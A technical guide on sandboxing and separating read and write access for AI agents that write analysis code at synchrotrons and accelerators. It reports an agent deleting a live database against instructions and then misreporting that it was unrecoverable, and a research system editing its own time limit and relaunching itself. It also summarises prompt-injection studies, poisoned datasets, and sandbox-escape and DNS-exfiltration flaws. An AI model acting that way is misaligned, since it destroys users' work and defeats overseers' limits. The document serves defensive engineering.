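# Running AI-generated analysis code at scientific facilities: sandboxes and separate read and write access

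## What a facility agent does and what its code can reach

Scientific user facilities are large research installations, such as synchrotrons, neutron sources and particle accelerators, where outside scientists come to run experiments. Since 2023, several facilities have connected language models to their documents, data and instruments. A model connected in this way is an agent, which works towards a goal by calling tools and running code. It can search a logbook, fetch a week of magnet readings and write a Python program to analyse them. Some facilities also let it change the machine's settings. Programs that the model writes during a session are called generated code, and nobody has reviewed and released them in advance. To run generated code safely, a facility has to limit what the code can reach and keep the path for reading data separate from the path for moving hardware.

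### The facility and its control system

The US Department of Energy (DOE) operates 28 user facilities, according to its *Office of Science User Facilities*. The DOE Office of Science uses the term only for federally sponsored facilities that accept users of any nationality or institution, allocate resources by merit review and charge no fee for non-proprietary work that users intend to publish. The people running an experiment are therefore often visitors, who know their samples better than they know the machine.

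The Advanced Light Source (ALS) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) in California is a typical case. It began operating in 1993 and had 1,597 users in fiscal year 2024, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Advanced Light Source (ALS)*. The facility's *About the ALS* explains that accelerators speed up bunches of electrons and guide them around a storage ring, producing bright light for more than 40 beamlines. A beamline is an experimental station with its own optics, sample stage and detectors.

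Operators run all this through a control system, the software and network used to read and set a facility's hardware. An older Advanced Light Source (ALS) page about its controls group lists more than 500 computers and a dozen networks, which connect to magnet power supplies, motors, vacuum pumps, temperature sensors and cameras. The ALS uses EPICS, the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System, which has also long linked the ring to the beamlines, according to *The Advanced Light Source Accelerator Control System at Ten Years from Commissioning* by Biocca, Brown and colleagues. In EPICS, each magnet current, valve state or motor position is a process variable (PV), a named value that a program can read and sometimes set. Reading and setting use the same network protocol, so a Python script can go from reading a magnet current to changing it with one more function call.

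The ALS has more than 230,000 PVs, according to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026). An archive service records their values over time, and staff analyse the records on separate computers, often in Jupyter notebooks. These documents mix text, code and plots, and a process called the Jupyter kernel executes the code. Because every beamline draws its light from the same ring, any interruption of the beam typically delays dozens of experiments by at least 30 minutes, and potentially by several hours.

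### From a request to a plot

The agent at the ALS is called Accelerator Assistant, and users reach it from a browser or a command line. One user asked it for the smallest and largest gap of every insertion device over the previous three days. Insertion devices are magnets with an adjustable gap, which affects the electron beam and the light a beamline receives.

A small language model first turned "last three days" into dates. Another component then matched "ID gap" to PV names by searching a database of about 10,000 important PVs through a narrow set of permitted queries. Using these names and dates, the system fetched the recorded values from the archive. Up to this point, it had only read data, using fixed software.

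The next step used generated code. Hellert and colleagues found that asking the model for a finished script in a single request gave brittle, over-designed programs, so they split the work into three calls. The first call produces a plan, the second a structured description of the expected results, and the third the shortest Python program that delivers them. The program ran in a Jupyter kernel, took the archived values and computed the minimum and maximum for each device. Every run at the ALS also saves a notebook, a results file and any figures, so that others can check and repeat the work. Even a pure analysis script therefore needs permission to write files somewhere, and a careless rule about where it can write can expose the raw data it has just read.

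The same request also included a scan of the insertion devices. For this, the agent wrote a second script that could move hardware and set the devices' gaps while measuring the beam. A third script drew the plot. All three were Python programs from the same agent, and Python does not stop an analysis script from setting a PV. Any restriction has to come from the environment each script runs in, so the ALS has a read-only mode for analysis and a write-enabled mode that requires an operator's approval.

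Data can also leave the facility in the agent's prompts to outside language models. The ALS runs some models on a graphics processor inside the control-room network and reaches others, from commercial providers, through a service that Berkeley Lab manages.

Reading and moving are harder to separate in practice than this example suggests. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at the Advanced Photon Source (APS), the synchrotron at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Staff wanted to know why the beam was oscillating at 60 Hz. Some power-supply readings change too fast for continuous archiving, so the data had to be collected on request. The agent configured and fired the data-acquisition trigger, searched the resulting waveforms and found one supply well above the others, which is now due for inspection.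 The agent was diagnosing a problem, but it had to change settings first. A facility that grants an agent "read access" has to decide whether that includes firing a trigger like this.

At the APS's hard X-ray nanoprobe, a user showed the agent overview images of a patterned device and asked for a fine scan around the centre of an interface. The agent fitted a straight line to the interface, computed its centre and passed the two coordinates in a single call to a scanning tool, which ran the scan there. If the fit had been wrong, confining the analysis code would not have helped, because the error would have been in the coordinates it returned. Only a check on those coordinates, at the scanning tool or further downstream, could have caught the error.

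### What stands between the code and the machine

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks, devices and computing resources a program can reach. Facilities often build one from a container, which is an isolated set of processes that shares the host's operating-system kernel (the core software that manages memory, files and devices). Not every container is a sandbox, because one that starts with the facility's data disks attached and an open connection to the control network restricts very little.

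A tool server is a program that offers an agent a fixed set of operations, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface through which agents find and call tools. How much it restricts the agent depends on which operations it offers. The nanoprobe tools that Du and colleagues list include one that acquires a coarse scan at a given location and one that executes Python code. The scanning tool can do only what its programmers wrote, but the Python tool can do whatever its environment permits, so the sandbox has to limit it.

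A gateway is a server between two networks that passes on only the control-system requests its rules permit. The *Gateway Users Guide* (Evans, 2005) describes the EPICS version, which acts as a client to the machine and a server to everyone else. It keeps one connection to the computer that hosts a PV, shares the value among many outside programs, and applies its own access rules in addition to that computer's. Analysis code can therefore read a live magnet current without connecting to the computer that controls the magnet.

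With these parts a facility can set up two kinds of access path. A read-only channel lets code obtain values or data but not change them. A write-enabled channel lets code change hardware settings or protected data. "Channel" here always means such a path, but control-room staff also use the word for a PV, and the EPICS protocol is named Channel Access. Phrases like "permitted channels" in a facility's documentation therefore usually refer to a list of PVs.

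Interlocks are mechanisms beneath all of this that block an unsafe hardware state, whatever software made the request. In May 2026, the developers of Lightfall, a control platform for beamlines, recorded a session in which an agent drove real hardware at the COSMIC-Scattering beamline. *Lightfall* (2026) places the agent and its tools entirely outside the safety system and leaves protection against damage and injury to the device controllers and independent hardware.

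### From early assistants to the control room

Prince, Chan and colleagues at Argonne built one of the first facility assistants, CALMS, and presented it in *Opportunities for Retrieval and Tool Augmented Large Language Models in Scientific Facilities* (2023). CALMS could search facility documents and use tools to operate an instrument. Its developers tried it with GPT-3.5 Turbo and an open model, Vicuna.

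In *GAIA*, Mayet (2024) connected an open-weights model to the controls of a research accelerator at DESY in Hamburg. The model ran on a computing cluster that needed no connection to the control system, while a client program inside the control network did all the reading and setting. When asked to cycle two magnets and post the result to the logbook, GAIA wrote a short Python program from ready-made actions and displayed it with the question "Do you want to run this code?" Mayet considered the ready-made actions a layer of safety because they leave less room for mistakes. He also observed that slight changes in the wording of a request sometimes changed the outcome substantially, so much depends on the person who decides whether to run the code.

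*VISION* (2024) describes a voice-controlled assistant that Mathur, van der Vleuten and colleagues built for an X-ray scattering beamline at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. A later project at the same beamline, described in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), connects its agents to the instrument through a bridge program. A person can close the bridge to cut the agents off immediately.

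In *Osprey*, Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025) credited GAIA and VISION as forerunners but judged that such custom-built systems would be hard to scale. They developed a general framework for control-room agents that produces a complete plan before calling any tool and can pause for approval. The Accelerator Assistant is the framework's deployment at the ALS. Hellert and his co-workers call it the first such system to carry out a multi-stage physics experiment on a production synchrotron.

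### The January 2026 workshop

By then, enough facilities were experimenting with agents that a common approach seemed worth seeking. Berkeley Lab hosted a workshop on 21 and 22 January 2026, and Hellert, Abramov and colleagues (2026) published its conclusions in *Agentic AI for User Facilities*. They report 100 participants from eight DOE facilities and two allied ones. The register lists staff of Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Oak Ridge and the SLAC laboratory in California, along with visitors from Diamond Light Source in Britain and the European XFEL in Germany. Participants first worked in groups on general topics such as agent design, then in field groups for accelerators, beamlines, computing, and nanoscience with biology and chemistry. According to Reichel, who reported on the event for the ALS, the organisers asked each field group what safe autonomy would look like in its area and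 what evidence would convince its community.

All of them arrived at a "co-pilot" model, in which the agent recommends and a person approves any step with serious consequences. The agent therefore had read-only access by default, and a person had to approve each write.

The reasons differ somewhat between fields. Accelerators are few, expensive and unlike one another, and an error on one can have large consequences. Their operators expect proof of reliability before they hand over any control, and the accelerator group rated its field's present readiness as low. Much of what operators want from an agent needs no write access, such as finding the right PVs, comparing a fault with past ones, or gathering records from scattered systems. Read-only access can provide this help immediately, while evidence for wider access accumulates. The beamline participants worried about visiting users who have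 little training and work outside normal hours. They also expected that a single high-profile failure could destroy trust in the approach. They concluded that people must keep checking models' factual claims until a model can reliably express its own uncertainty.

A further recommendation was to treat an agent as a facility user with delegated rights rather than as privileged automation, under the access rules that already apply to people. How to do this is only partly settled. The computing group named authentication and authorisation for agents as the critical barrier, especially for long tasks that span facilities.

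The consensus is a professional judgement, and the participants did not test read-only defaults against any alternative. They were also not a balanced sample, since roughly two thirds of the names on the register are from Berkeley Lab and the organising committee's chair, Thorsten Hellert, leads the development of Osprey. Still, the argument does not depend much on who made it. Withholding write access by default gives up little when most of the useful work is reading and an interruption loses half an hour across 40 beamlines.

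### Wider deployment

*Status of Osprey* (Hellert, Martino and colleagues, May 2026) reports deployments at seven DOE accelerator facilities and describes how the agent was used at three of them. One use was the insertion-device scan at the ALS. At SLAC, the agent set up and ran an optimisation that improved the X-ray laser's pulses. At Fermilab, it compared logbook entries with live readings and found that an old explanation no longer fitted the machine. Berkeley Lab says that fusion facilities and large observatories are also adopting the framework.

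Osprey's developers had since replaced their own planning software with Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, because products of that kind change within weeks and a small facility team cannot keep up. The facility keeps control of the operator interface, the safety checks, the tool servers and the connections to hardware. The boundaries around the agent now matter more, because the software that writes the code comes from an outside company and may behave differently after the next update.

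The APS recommendations followed in September 2026. Du and colleagues advise facilities to treat an agent as a "fallible operator" and to enforce every limit in software or hardware that works independently of the model. They found that Argonne's beamline and accelerator teams had separately arrived at much the same structure, although six of the paper's authors had also registered for the Berkeley workshop.

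A beamline is a natural unit, so a facility can give each one its own tool server, permissions and a queue that admits one operation at a time. The APS accelerator, by contrast, has a single control system with a few million PVs and no such internal divisions, and every beamline depends on the machine it controls. The Argonne team therefore keeps the large majority of the accelerator deployment read-only and allows changes to the machine only within well-defined measurement procedures, such as a magnet scan in the injector.

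## Decide what must be protected, and from what

Keeping an accelerator mostly read-only, as the Argonne team does, protects the machine, but a script with no access to hardware can still harm the measurements, other users' files or the accuracy of the result. Before choosing safeguards, a facility therefore has to list what an agent's code could damage and how, because a safeguard that stops a programming mistake may do nothing against false data.

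### What is at stake

Hellert and colleagues warn that one mistuned radio-frequency setting or wrong magnet current on an accelerator can cause long downtime, loss of the beam or damage to hardware. Visiting groups often have only a few days at a beamline and may be unable to make up the lost time.

Some equipment is too hazardous to let an agent control. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Duke University that writes and runs control programs for a trapped-ion experiment. The system rejects any script that operates the gas valve or high-voltage line of an oxygen doser, and the agent has no interface to the oven that supplies the atoms.

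Raw data may be harder to replace than a broken part, because repeating a measurement takes new beam time and sometimes a new sample. An analysis script only needs to read the raw files, but if its account can also write to them, one wrong file path can overwrite a night's data. The same disks often hold other groups' work, some of it unpublished or commercially sensitive. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026) lists the exposure of a partner institution's unpublished results and the interruption of simulations on shared computers among the risks.

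Passwords and access keys need separate protection. Code that can read a key can use it for everything the key permits, and a copied key keeps working after the session ends. Du and colleagues therefore recommend keeping credentials inside the service that needs them, where the agent cannot see them.

The analysis can also produce wrong results, which a sandbox does not prevent. A program can finish without an error message, stay inside its permitted folders and still produce a wrong number that a visitor later publishes.

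### Ordinary error

Generated code can do harm even without an attacker. In self-driving laboratories, where software plans and runs the experiments, accidents can be caused by a misunderstood prompt, a bug in the generated code or a bug in a third-party package it loads, according to *The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs* (2025).

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes mishaps with a system that researchers at Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia developed to automate machine-learning research. In one run, the generated code saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model in training) after every update step and took up nearly a terabyte of storage. Saving checkpoints is good practice, but the code did it too often. The system also occasionally imported Python libraries that its developers did not recognise.

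Write access makes such mistakes much more serious. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He reported that the agent had deleted the application's live database, although he had told it to change nothing without his permission. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically.

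Lemkin's instruction was clear, but it was only text in a conversation, and the agent was still able to delete the data. A facility that only tells its agent to leave the raw data alone runs the same risk.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

A language model receives its instructions and its working material as text, and it can follow a sentence in a document as if it were a request from its user. Exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. The attack is indirect when someone plants the text in a document or database and another person's agent later reads it.

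Some researchers have already tried this in their own papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) describes preprints with concealed instructions to the AI systems that reviewers might use. In a test for that article, the hidden text made no difference when the user explicitly asked for critical comments.

Research agents are especially vulnerable because so much of their work is reading. For them, "the corpus is the input" (*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, 2026). At a facility, the corpus includes logbook entries, papers, and the sample names and comments that visitors type into file headers. The Duke group assumed that free text in experiment logs or error messages could lead the agent to issue an unsafe command, so it designed protections that don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

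In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such attacks work on agents that query databases and write Python to analyse the results. They devised 14 attack techniques and generated 25 test cases for each, using the target databases' real table and column names. They ran the cases on four open-source agents and two commercial services, then repeated them on one agent with three other language models, for a total of 3,075 tests.

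The technique closest to a facility's situation placed code in fields that outsiders can fill in, such as free-text notes and file paths. It had an unauthorised effect in 16% to 68% of cases, depending on the open-source agent. For one agent, DB-GPT, the rate was 68% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 16% with GPT-5.2, and it was above zero with all four models tested. Each of these rates is based on only 25 cases.

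DB-GPT runs generated code in a container, which limited how far takeovers spread but did not prevent them. Across the six techniques for taking over an agent, about 41% of the attacks on DB-GPT had some effect, the highest share among the four open-source agents, but none got out of the container. On each of the other three agents, between 3% and 9% of attacks reached the host computer, the network or files outside the permitted workspace. The agents also differ in other ways, so the container may not account for the whole difference.

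A service that blocks injected code can still be misled by false information in a document. Databricks Genie Code, one of the two commercial services tested, blocked every attempt at code injection. But when the attackers supplied a document with a false rule or a forged policy, both services gave the attackers' answer in 80% to 88% of cases. The test databases came from business fields such as finance and e-commerce, so these percentages can't be used to predict results for beamline data.

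A public competition produced much lower success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The competition counted an attack only if it also met rules on concealment, whereas Wang and colleagues counted any unauthorised effect. Robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its capability, so a facility cannot assume that a more capable model is safer.

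False data can mislead an agent even without a hidden instruction. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) altered existing datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of autonomous vehicles, and added misleading descriptions. They put the altered versions in private repositories that looked public to the agents. Three commercial agents then researched the topics in 450 runs, with prompts that mentioned no dataset. In about half the runs, the final report presented the false finding without a caveat. The agents flagged the manipulation in 6% of runs.

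Prompts that demanded critical analysis did not improve detection, but a structured check of each dataset's origin reduced the attack's success rate to zero. The most useful warning signs were disagreement with related datasets and simple statistical anomalies, such as impossible values. Outsiders would find it harder to alter a facility's own archive than to upload a file to a public repository, but users often bring reference data from elsewhere. A sandbox would not have helped in these runs, because the false conclusion came from the data, not from anything the code did to its surroundings.

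### Pursuing a task past its limits

An agent may also override a limit because the limit blocks the result its user requested. The developers of the AI Scientist set a time limit for each experiment. When experiments ran over, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it wrote a command that made the script relaunch itself, and the number of Python processes grew until someone intervened by hand. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reproduces both changes to the code.

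In 2024 the developers wrote that the system had "minimal direct sandboxing", but the 2026 retelling describes a controlled sandbox with hard-coded time limits. In either case, the system could edit the code that set the time limit, so the limit was only a default setting. Enforcing it would have required a timer that the script could not change.

Neither account gives evidence that the software intended to escape. Changing a number in the code is an obvious repair for software meant to edit code until an experiment finishes, and the relaunch may have been a plain bug. The case is also two years old. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, includes a more recent measurement. In one of those papers, agents given realistic prompts took actions outside their assignment, without malicious purpose, at rates of up to 17.1%.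 At a beamline, an agent might similarly restart a stalled detector program that another group is using.

### Scientists already run unreviewed scripts

Scientists have long run scripts that nobody else has checked, and a careless one can delete data or disturb a beam. It is therefore partly right to object that a facility is inconsistent if it trusts a visitor's own code but confines an agent's. Making raw data read-only would also protect it from a tired physicist's mistakes, so there is no reason to reserve that safeguard for agents.

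However, agents do increase the amount of code that nobody reads. At the ALS, an agent prepared the three programs for the insertion-device request in a few minutes, while a person would have needed several hours. Physicists also notice mistakes during those hours of writing and debugging. If several beamlines use the same model, they may also receive the same faulty code.

A physicist also normally knows where the commands in a hand-written script came from, but an agent's script may contain text from a logbook entry or a stranger's data file, as in the code-injection tests. The user who asked for a plot will not know this unless they read the program.

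An agent that damages equipment cannot be held responsible as a physicist can, so the facility needs a record that ties each action to a person. *Lightfall* writes every tool call to the beamline logbook, with its parameters and the authenticated user who triggered it. For this to work, the agent must act under that user's identity. Wang and colleagues point out that many data agents instead connect through one shared account with wider rights than most users have, so the database cannot identify which user is behind a request.

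### What isolation costs

The few measured overheads of isolation are modest, which weakens the other common objection, that isolation takes more time than it saves. Rashidi cites an overhead of less than 30% on most queries for IsolateGPT, which separates the third-party components of a language-model system from one another. DeltaBox, which lets an agent return to an earlier state after a mistake, saves or restores that state in less than 10 milliseconds, but neither figure comes from beamline analysis.

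The insertion-device scan at the ALS is closer to this case. Its scripts ran in containers, and preparation took only a few minutes. Even if isolation had added 30%, the user would have lost a minute or two, far less than is lost to a single beam interruption. The developers themselves estimated that the work would take several hours manually, but their comparison leaves out the staff time needed to set up and maintain the containers.

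Isolation can also save time. One of the papers in Rashidi's survey reviewed 290 public reports of agent misuse and found that users routinely had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. If an analysis script cannot reach hardware or alter raw data, it can run without approval, and the operator can concentrate on the few requests that need a decision.

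Too tight a sandbox would block useful behavior. The AI Scientist's developers also saw benefits from the lack of guardrails, because the system repaired a recurring error in its own code and sometimes produced plots they had not expected. A sandbox can still let the agent edit and rerun its code, provided the agent cannot change the time limit or storage quota.

### Sorting requests by consequence

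A facility can collect requests from its users and work out the worst plausible consequence of each one and the least access it needs. The wording of a request is a poor guide to the access it needs, since even the 60 Hz diagnosis at the APS required changing settings.

The table below runs from the mildest consequence to the most serious. These consequences are judgements, not records of accidents. The insertion-device plot comes from the ALS. Du and colleagues describe the 60 Hz search, the fine scan and the survey of beam position monitors. In the survey, an agent counted two years of dropouts to identify the units most in need of repair. The detector-image and magnet requests are typical examples.

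A task that needs less access can still do more harm. A group could lose its data when code analyses detector images, even though that work needs no access to hardware. Capturing waveforms needs some write access, but little can go wrong.

| Request | Worst plausible consequence | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plot the smallest and largest gap of each insertion device over three days | A wrong plot, which the user can check against the archive | Read-only access to the archive; a scratch folder for the plot |
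| Count two years of beam-position-monitor dropouts | Technicians repair the wrong units, or a huge query slows the archive for everyone | Read-only access to the archive, with limits on query size and running time |
| Capture power-supply waveforms to find a 60 Hz oscillation | Wrong trigger settings spoil the capture or disturb another measurement | Write access to the trigger settings only; read-only access to the waveforms |
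| Analyse a visiting group's detector images with public reference data | Loss of raw data, exposure of another group's files, or a false published result | Read-only access to that group's data and to checked reference data; a separate output folder |
| Run a fine scan around the centre of an interface | A scan in the wrong place wastes beam time, or a collision damages the sample or optics | Read-only access for the analysis code; write access only through a scanning tool that checks the coordinates |
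| Change the current in a storage-ring magnet | Every beamline loses beam for at least half an hour, and hardware may suffer damage | Write access to that magnet alone, within fixed limits and with an operator's approval |

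## Build the sandbox for analysis code

Python does not limit what a script can access, so the sandbox has to keep the script away from other groups' files, the network and the hardware. Staff first choose how to isolate the script, then decide which files it can use, what account and limits it runs under, and which addresses it can contact.

### Choose the isolation

A program must make a system call, which is a request to the operating-system kernel, each time it opens a file, starts a process or sends network traffic. Isolation methods differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel a sandboxed program can call. If that part of the kernel has a flaw, code in the sandbox may be able to act on the host with the kernel's rights, which cover every file and process on the machine.

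Running the script as a separate process keeps a crash from stopping the agent, but protects little else. The script can still read every file and key that its account can read. Linux lets a process give up rights before it runs untrusted code. Landlock restricts the directories and network ports the process can use, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines the two in a tool that needs no administrator rights. On its developers' workstation, the tool added about 5 milliseconds to start-up, and a database ran inside it at normal speed. It allowed or blocked actions as intended in all ten checks, though this was a small test by its own developers. They do not claim that it protects against kernel flaws, and they recommend a small virtual machine where hostile users share a computer.

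Bubblewrap launches a script using namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own view of files, other processes and the network. If staff leave a directory out of the view, the script has no path to it. The script still shares the whole kernel with the host. It usually also uses software from the host's own directories, so a routine update of the host can change the analysis environment.

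A rootless container adds an image, which packages the program's libraries, and starts under an ordinary account. It shares the host's kernel and also depends on the container runtime, the program that sets it up. Rashidi cites a 2024 flaw, since patched, in runc, a runtime that many agent sandboxes use. The flaw let a specially made container reach the host's files, which at a beamline could include the disks with everyone's raw data. For this reason, the coding-agent sandbox in *Steerability via constraints* (2026) uses containers, even rootless ones, only for jobs that need a graphics processor (GPU) and runs everything else in a virtual machine.

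gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the script and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program. When a script asks for its process number, gVisor looks it up in its own table, and the host's kernel never receives the request. Some calls still lead to requests to the host, but a filter limits which ones gVisor itself can make. An attacker would normally need one flaw in gVisor and another in the narrow part of the host's kernel that remains open. The disadvantage is compatibility, because a script cannot use any kernel feature that gVisor's developers have not rebuilt.

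A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. *SideKernel* (2026) explains that to reach the host, code would have to break out through the virtual machine monitor, the program that supplies the virtual hardware. Amazon's monitor, Firecracker, emulates only a few devices and boots in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026).

Even so, a virtual machine can share the host's network code. In October 2026, the security researcher Paulos Yibelo disclosed a flaw in it that let programs inside a Firecracker machine take over the host, as reported in iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*. The fault was in how Linux handled network packets from the virtual machine, not in Firecracker or the kernel's virtualisation code. Operators have to patch the host's kernel and restart the host, because changes inside the virtual machine don't help.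 Yibelo ran Firecracker with administrator rights and without its "jailer", a wrapper that restricts the monitor, so a properly configured host would have limited what he could do next. An analysis machine with no network card would not have exposed the flawed code.

The start-up times below come from Wang and Zheng's comparison. They benchmarked only Sandlock and Docker, a widely used container system, so the other values are rough.

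| Isolation | What it shares with the host | Start-up | GPU use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process with Landlock and seccomp rules | The kernel and the installed software | 6 ms | Through the host's driver |
| Bubblewrap | The kernel and usually the installed software | 30 ms | Through the host's driver, if staff add the device files |
| Rootless container | The kernel; the runtime is a further weak point | 300 ms | Through the host's driver, with matching libraries |
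| gVisor | A filtered part of the kernel | 200 ms | Selected NVIDIA models and driver versions |
| Virtual machine (Firecracker) | The monitor, the host's virtualisation code and, if connected, its network code | 100 ms | None among Firecracker's few devices; other monitors can hand over a whole GPU |

The table runs roughly from weakest to strongest, based on each sandbox's design rather than on measurements. Rashidi found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark. One paper in his survey shows that capable models can find and exploit known kinds of container weakness, including simple configuration mistakes. A carefully configured container may therefore protect a facility better than a virtual machine connected to every disk.

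### What isolation costs an analysis job

Start-up time hardly matters for a reconstruction that runs for an hour, but it matters more when an agent runs dozens of short snippets a minute, as coding agents often do. In that case, a facility can keep one Jupyter kernel running inside the sandbox for the whole session, so that start-up happens only once.

With gVisor, the larger slowdown comes from file access. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no slowdown for computation or memory access, since the program's instructions run directly on the processor. System calls, which scripts use to read files, are slower. At the Chinese company Ant, intercepting one took about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for an ordinary Linux call, according to gVisor (2021). The total delay depends on how a script reads its data. Reading 200 GB in 1 MB pieces takes 200,000 calls, and interception adds well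 under a second. Reading it in 4 kB pieces takes about 50 million calls, and interception adds more than half a minute.

Access to files on the host adds a further step. For security, gVisor sends file requests to a separate process instead of giving the sandboxed process direct access, as gVisor's *Rootfs Overlay* (2023) explains. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment in healthcare, reports an overhead of 20% to 40% for sequential reads and 2 to 5 milliseconds for opening a network connection. The *Performance Guide* reports little fundamental overhead for raw disk access, but its benchmarks used an old Linux version and mostly gVisor's slowest way of intercepting system calls. A facility should time one of its own scripts on its own storage before it decides.

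### GPUs, batch schedulers and shared disks

GPUs weaken the sandbox's isolation because the analysis code has to use a large driver inside the host's kernel. gVisor forwards the code's requests to NVIDIA's driver with little checking, so the sandbox is exposed to flaws in any driver feature that gVisor supports, according to gVisor's *GPU Support*. Staff therefore have to install driver updates promptly, with or without gVisor. With gVisor, they also need a driver version that it lists, because it accepts only exact matches. Many centres divide one large GPU among several jobs through NVIDIA's multi-instance feature, but gVisor does not provide the device files that this feature mainly uses.

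Large analyses often run at a computing centre, where hundreds of users share the machines and a scheduler such as Slurm queues jobs and assigns each one processors, memory and time. Users have no administrator rights and usually can't start virtual machines, so rootless containers are the practical choice. Apptainer, which many centres use, runs each container under the account of the user who starts it and stores the software image in a single file, which suits large shared file systems. For GPU work, its `--nv` option makes the host's driver libraries available inside the container. Apptainer's *GPU Support (NVIDIA CUDA & AMD ROCm)* notes that the host needs a working driver with matching CUDA libraries, and that the application must be compatible with both the CUDA version and the GPU.

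Apptainer's default settings usually give a container access to the user's home directory, the current directory and the host's network, so generated code could read the user's SSH keys and send them elsewhere. Staff have to switch these off with options such as `--containall` for the files and `--net --network none` for the network. Generated code could also escape the sandbox by submitting a new Slurm job, which would start outside the container with all the user's rights. The container should therefore exclude Slurm's submission commands and the socket they use to prove the user's identity.

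The shared file system is also a reason to prefer a separate node for agent jobs. An ordinary container escape lets the code read whatever the user can read. If the code exploits a kernel flaw, it could take control of the node and perhaps get the files of every group whose data the node can reach.

### Give the program its files

Staff protect a folder best by leaving it out of the sandbox. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a community scheme published in March 2026, rates each protection from 0 to 4. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, explains that a convention the program can ignore scores 1, a rule the kernel enforces irreversibly scores 3, and a resource that does not exist inside the sandbox scores 4. Most of the scheme's product ratings are based on the products' documentation rather than on tests, but the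 scale is useful for comparing two ways to protect the same data.

Staff should therefore list what the program gets, not what it must avoid. Lists of forbidden commands do badly in practice. Rashidi cites a test of 1,709 such lists from public code, in which between 69.0% and 98.6% proved fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. An allowlist of mounts is shorter and has no such gaps to find. (A mount makes a directory from the host available at some path inside the sandbox.)

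The sandbox should mount raw data, calibration files and software read-only, so that the kernel blocks every attempt to write to them, whether it comes from a mistyped path or an instruction hidden in a file header. The permissions on the original files should also deny write access to the account that runs the code, so that one wrong mount option doesn't make the data writable. The script should be read-only too. The program then can't edit its own file, so the saved copy is the code that ran, and the agent has to submit a corrected version as a new run.

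The code writes to two directories. A scratch directory holds temporary files and is deleted after the job, while an output directory keeps the results. Many tools fail if they can't write temporary files, and Wang and Zheng found that granting access to these directories was the main adjustment common build tools needed.

Sometimes the agent has to change existing files, such as a group's analysis scripts. *Steerability via constraints* mounts the original code read-only and lets the agent work on a copy, with no writable path back to the original. Sandlock instead captures every change separately, so a person can inspect the changes and keep or discard them. Either method suits a beamline's shared scripts, where an agent's repair for one group could break another group's analysis.

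Results also need caution, because unreviewed code produced them and other programs will open them. An output folder can contain a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another path. If a copying program with wider access rights follows the link, it may publish a file the sandbox could not read. Python's pickle files can execute code when someone loads them. A facility can avoid both problems by copying only ordinary files and accepting only formats that hold data, such as HDF5, TIFF, CSV and PNG. Saved notebooks should open as text until a person decides to run them.

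### Set the account and the limits

Generated code should run under an account that has no administrator rights and belongs to no group that can operate a beamline. The job can run as the visiting user, or under a separate account for each experiment with a record of who started it. Either way, the job should have fewer rights than the user has at a keyboard.

Linux can measure and limit the resources a group of processes uses through control groups (cgroups). Slurm can use cgroups to hold a job to the memory and processors it requested, but only if the centre has switched this enforcement on, so staff can't tell from the job script alone whether the limits apply. Sandlock sets limits without cgroups by watching the program's system calls. Wang and Zheng consider this sufficient for buggy code but recommend cgroups for code that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine's resources.

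Each limit stops a particular kind of accident. A process limit would have stopped the AI Scientist from repeatedly relaunching itself, and a disk quota would have stopped it from saving too many checkpoints. The timer has to run outside the sandbox. Memory limits for ordinary processes do not cover the GPU's own memory, so a job needs a whole GPU or a hardware-enforced partition. It is also worth limiting the number of files on a large shared file system, because millions of tiny files can slow everyone's work while using little space.

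### Start with no network

Analysis code usually needs no network access if its input files are already in place. Staff can start by blocking all access and allow an address only when a real job fails without it. Commercial sandboxes may instead have open access by default. Vercel, a cloud company that sells sandboxes for generated code, gives each new sandbox unrestricted internet access unless the customer chooses a stricter policy. Its strictest mode blocks all outgoing traffic, including DNS, the service that turns hostnames into network addresses.

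Facilities can easily overlook DNS when they block a sandbox's network access. Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter offered a sandbox mode that supposedly had no network access but still allowed DNS queries. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reports that the security company BeyondTrust showed code could use these queries to send out data and receive commands. Amazon said the service worked as intended and advised customers who needed complete isolation to use its private-network mode. A sandbox without any network interface avoids the problem, unless staff mount a socket that lets the code look up names through a service on the host.

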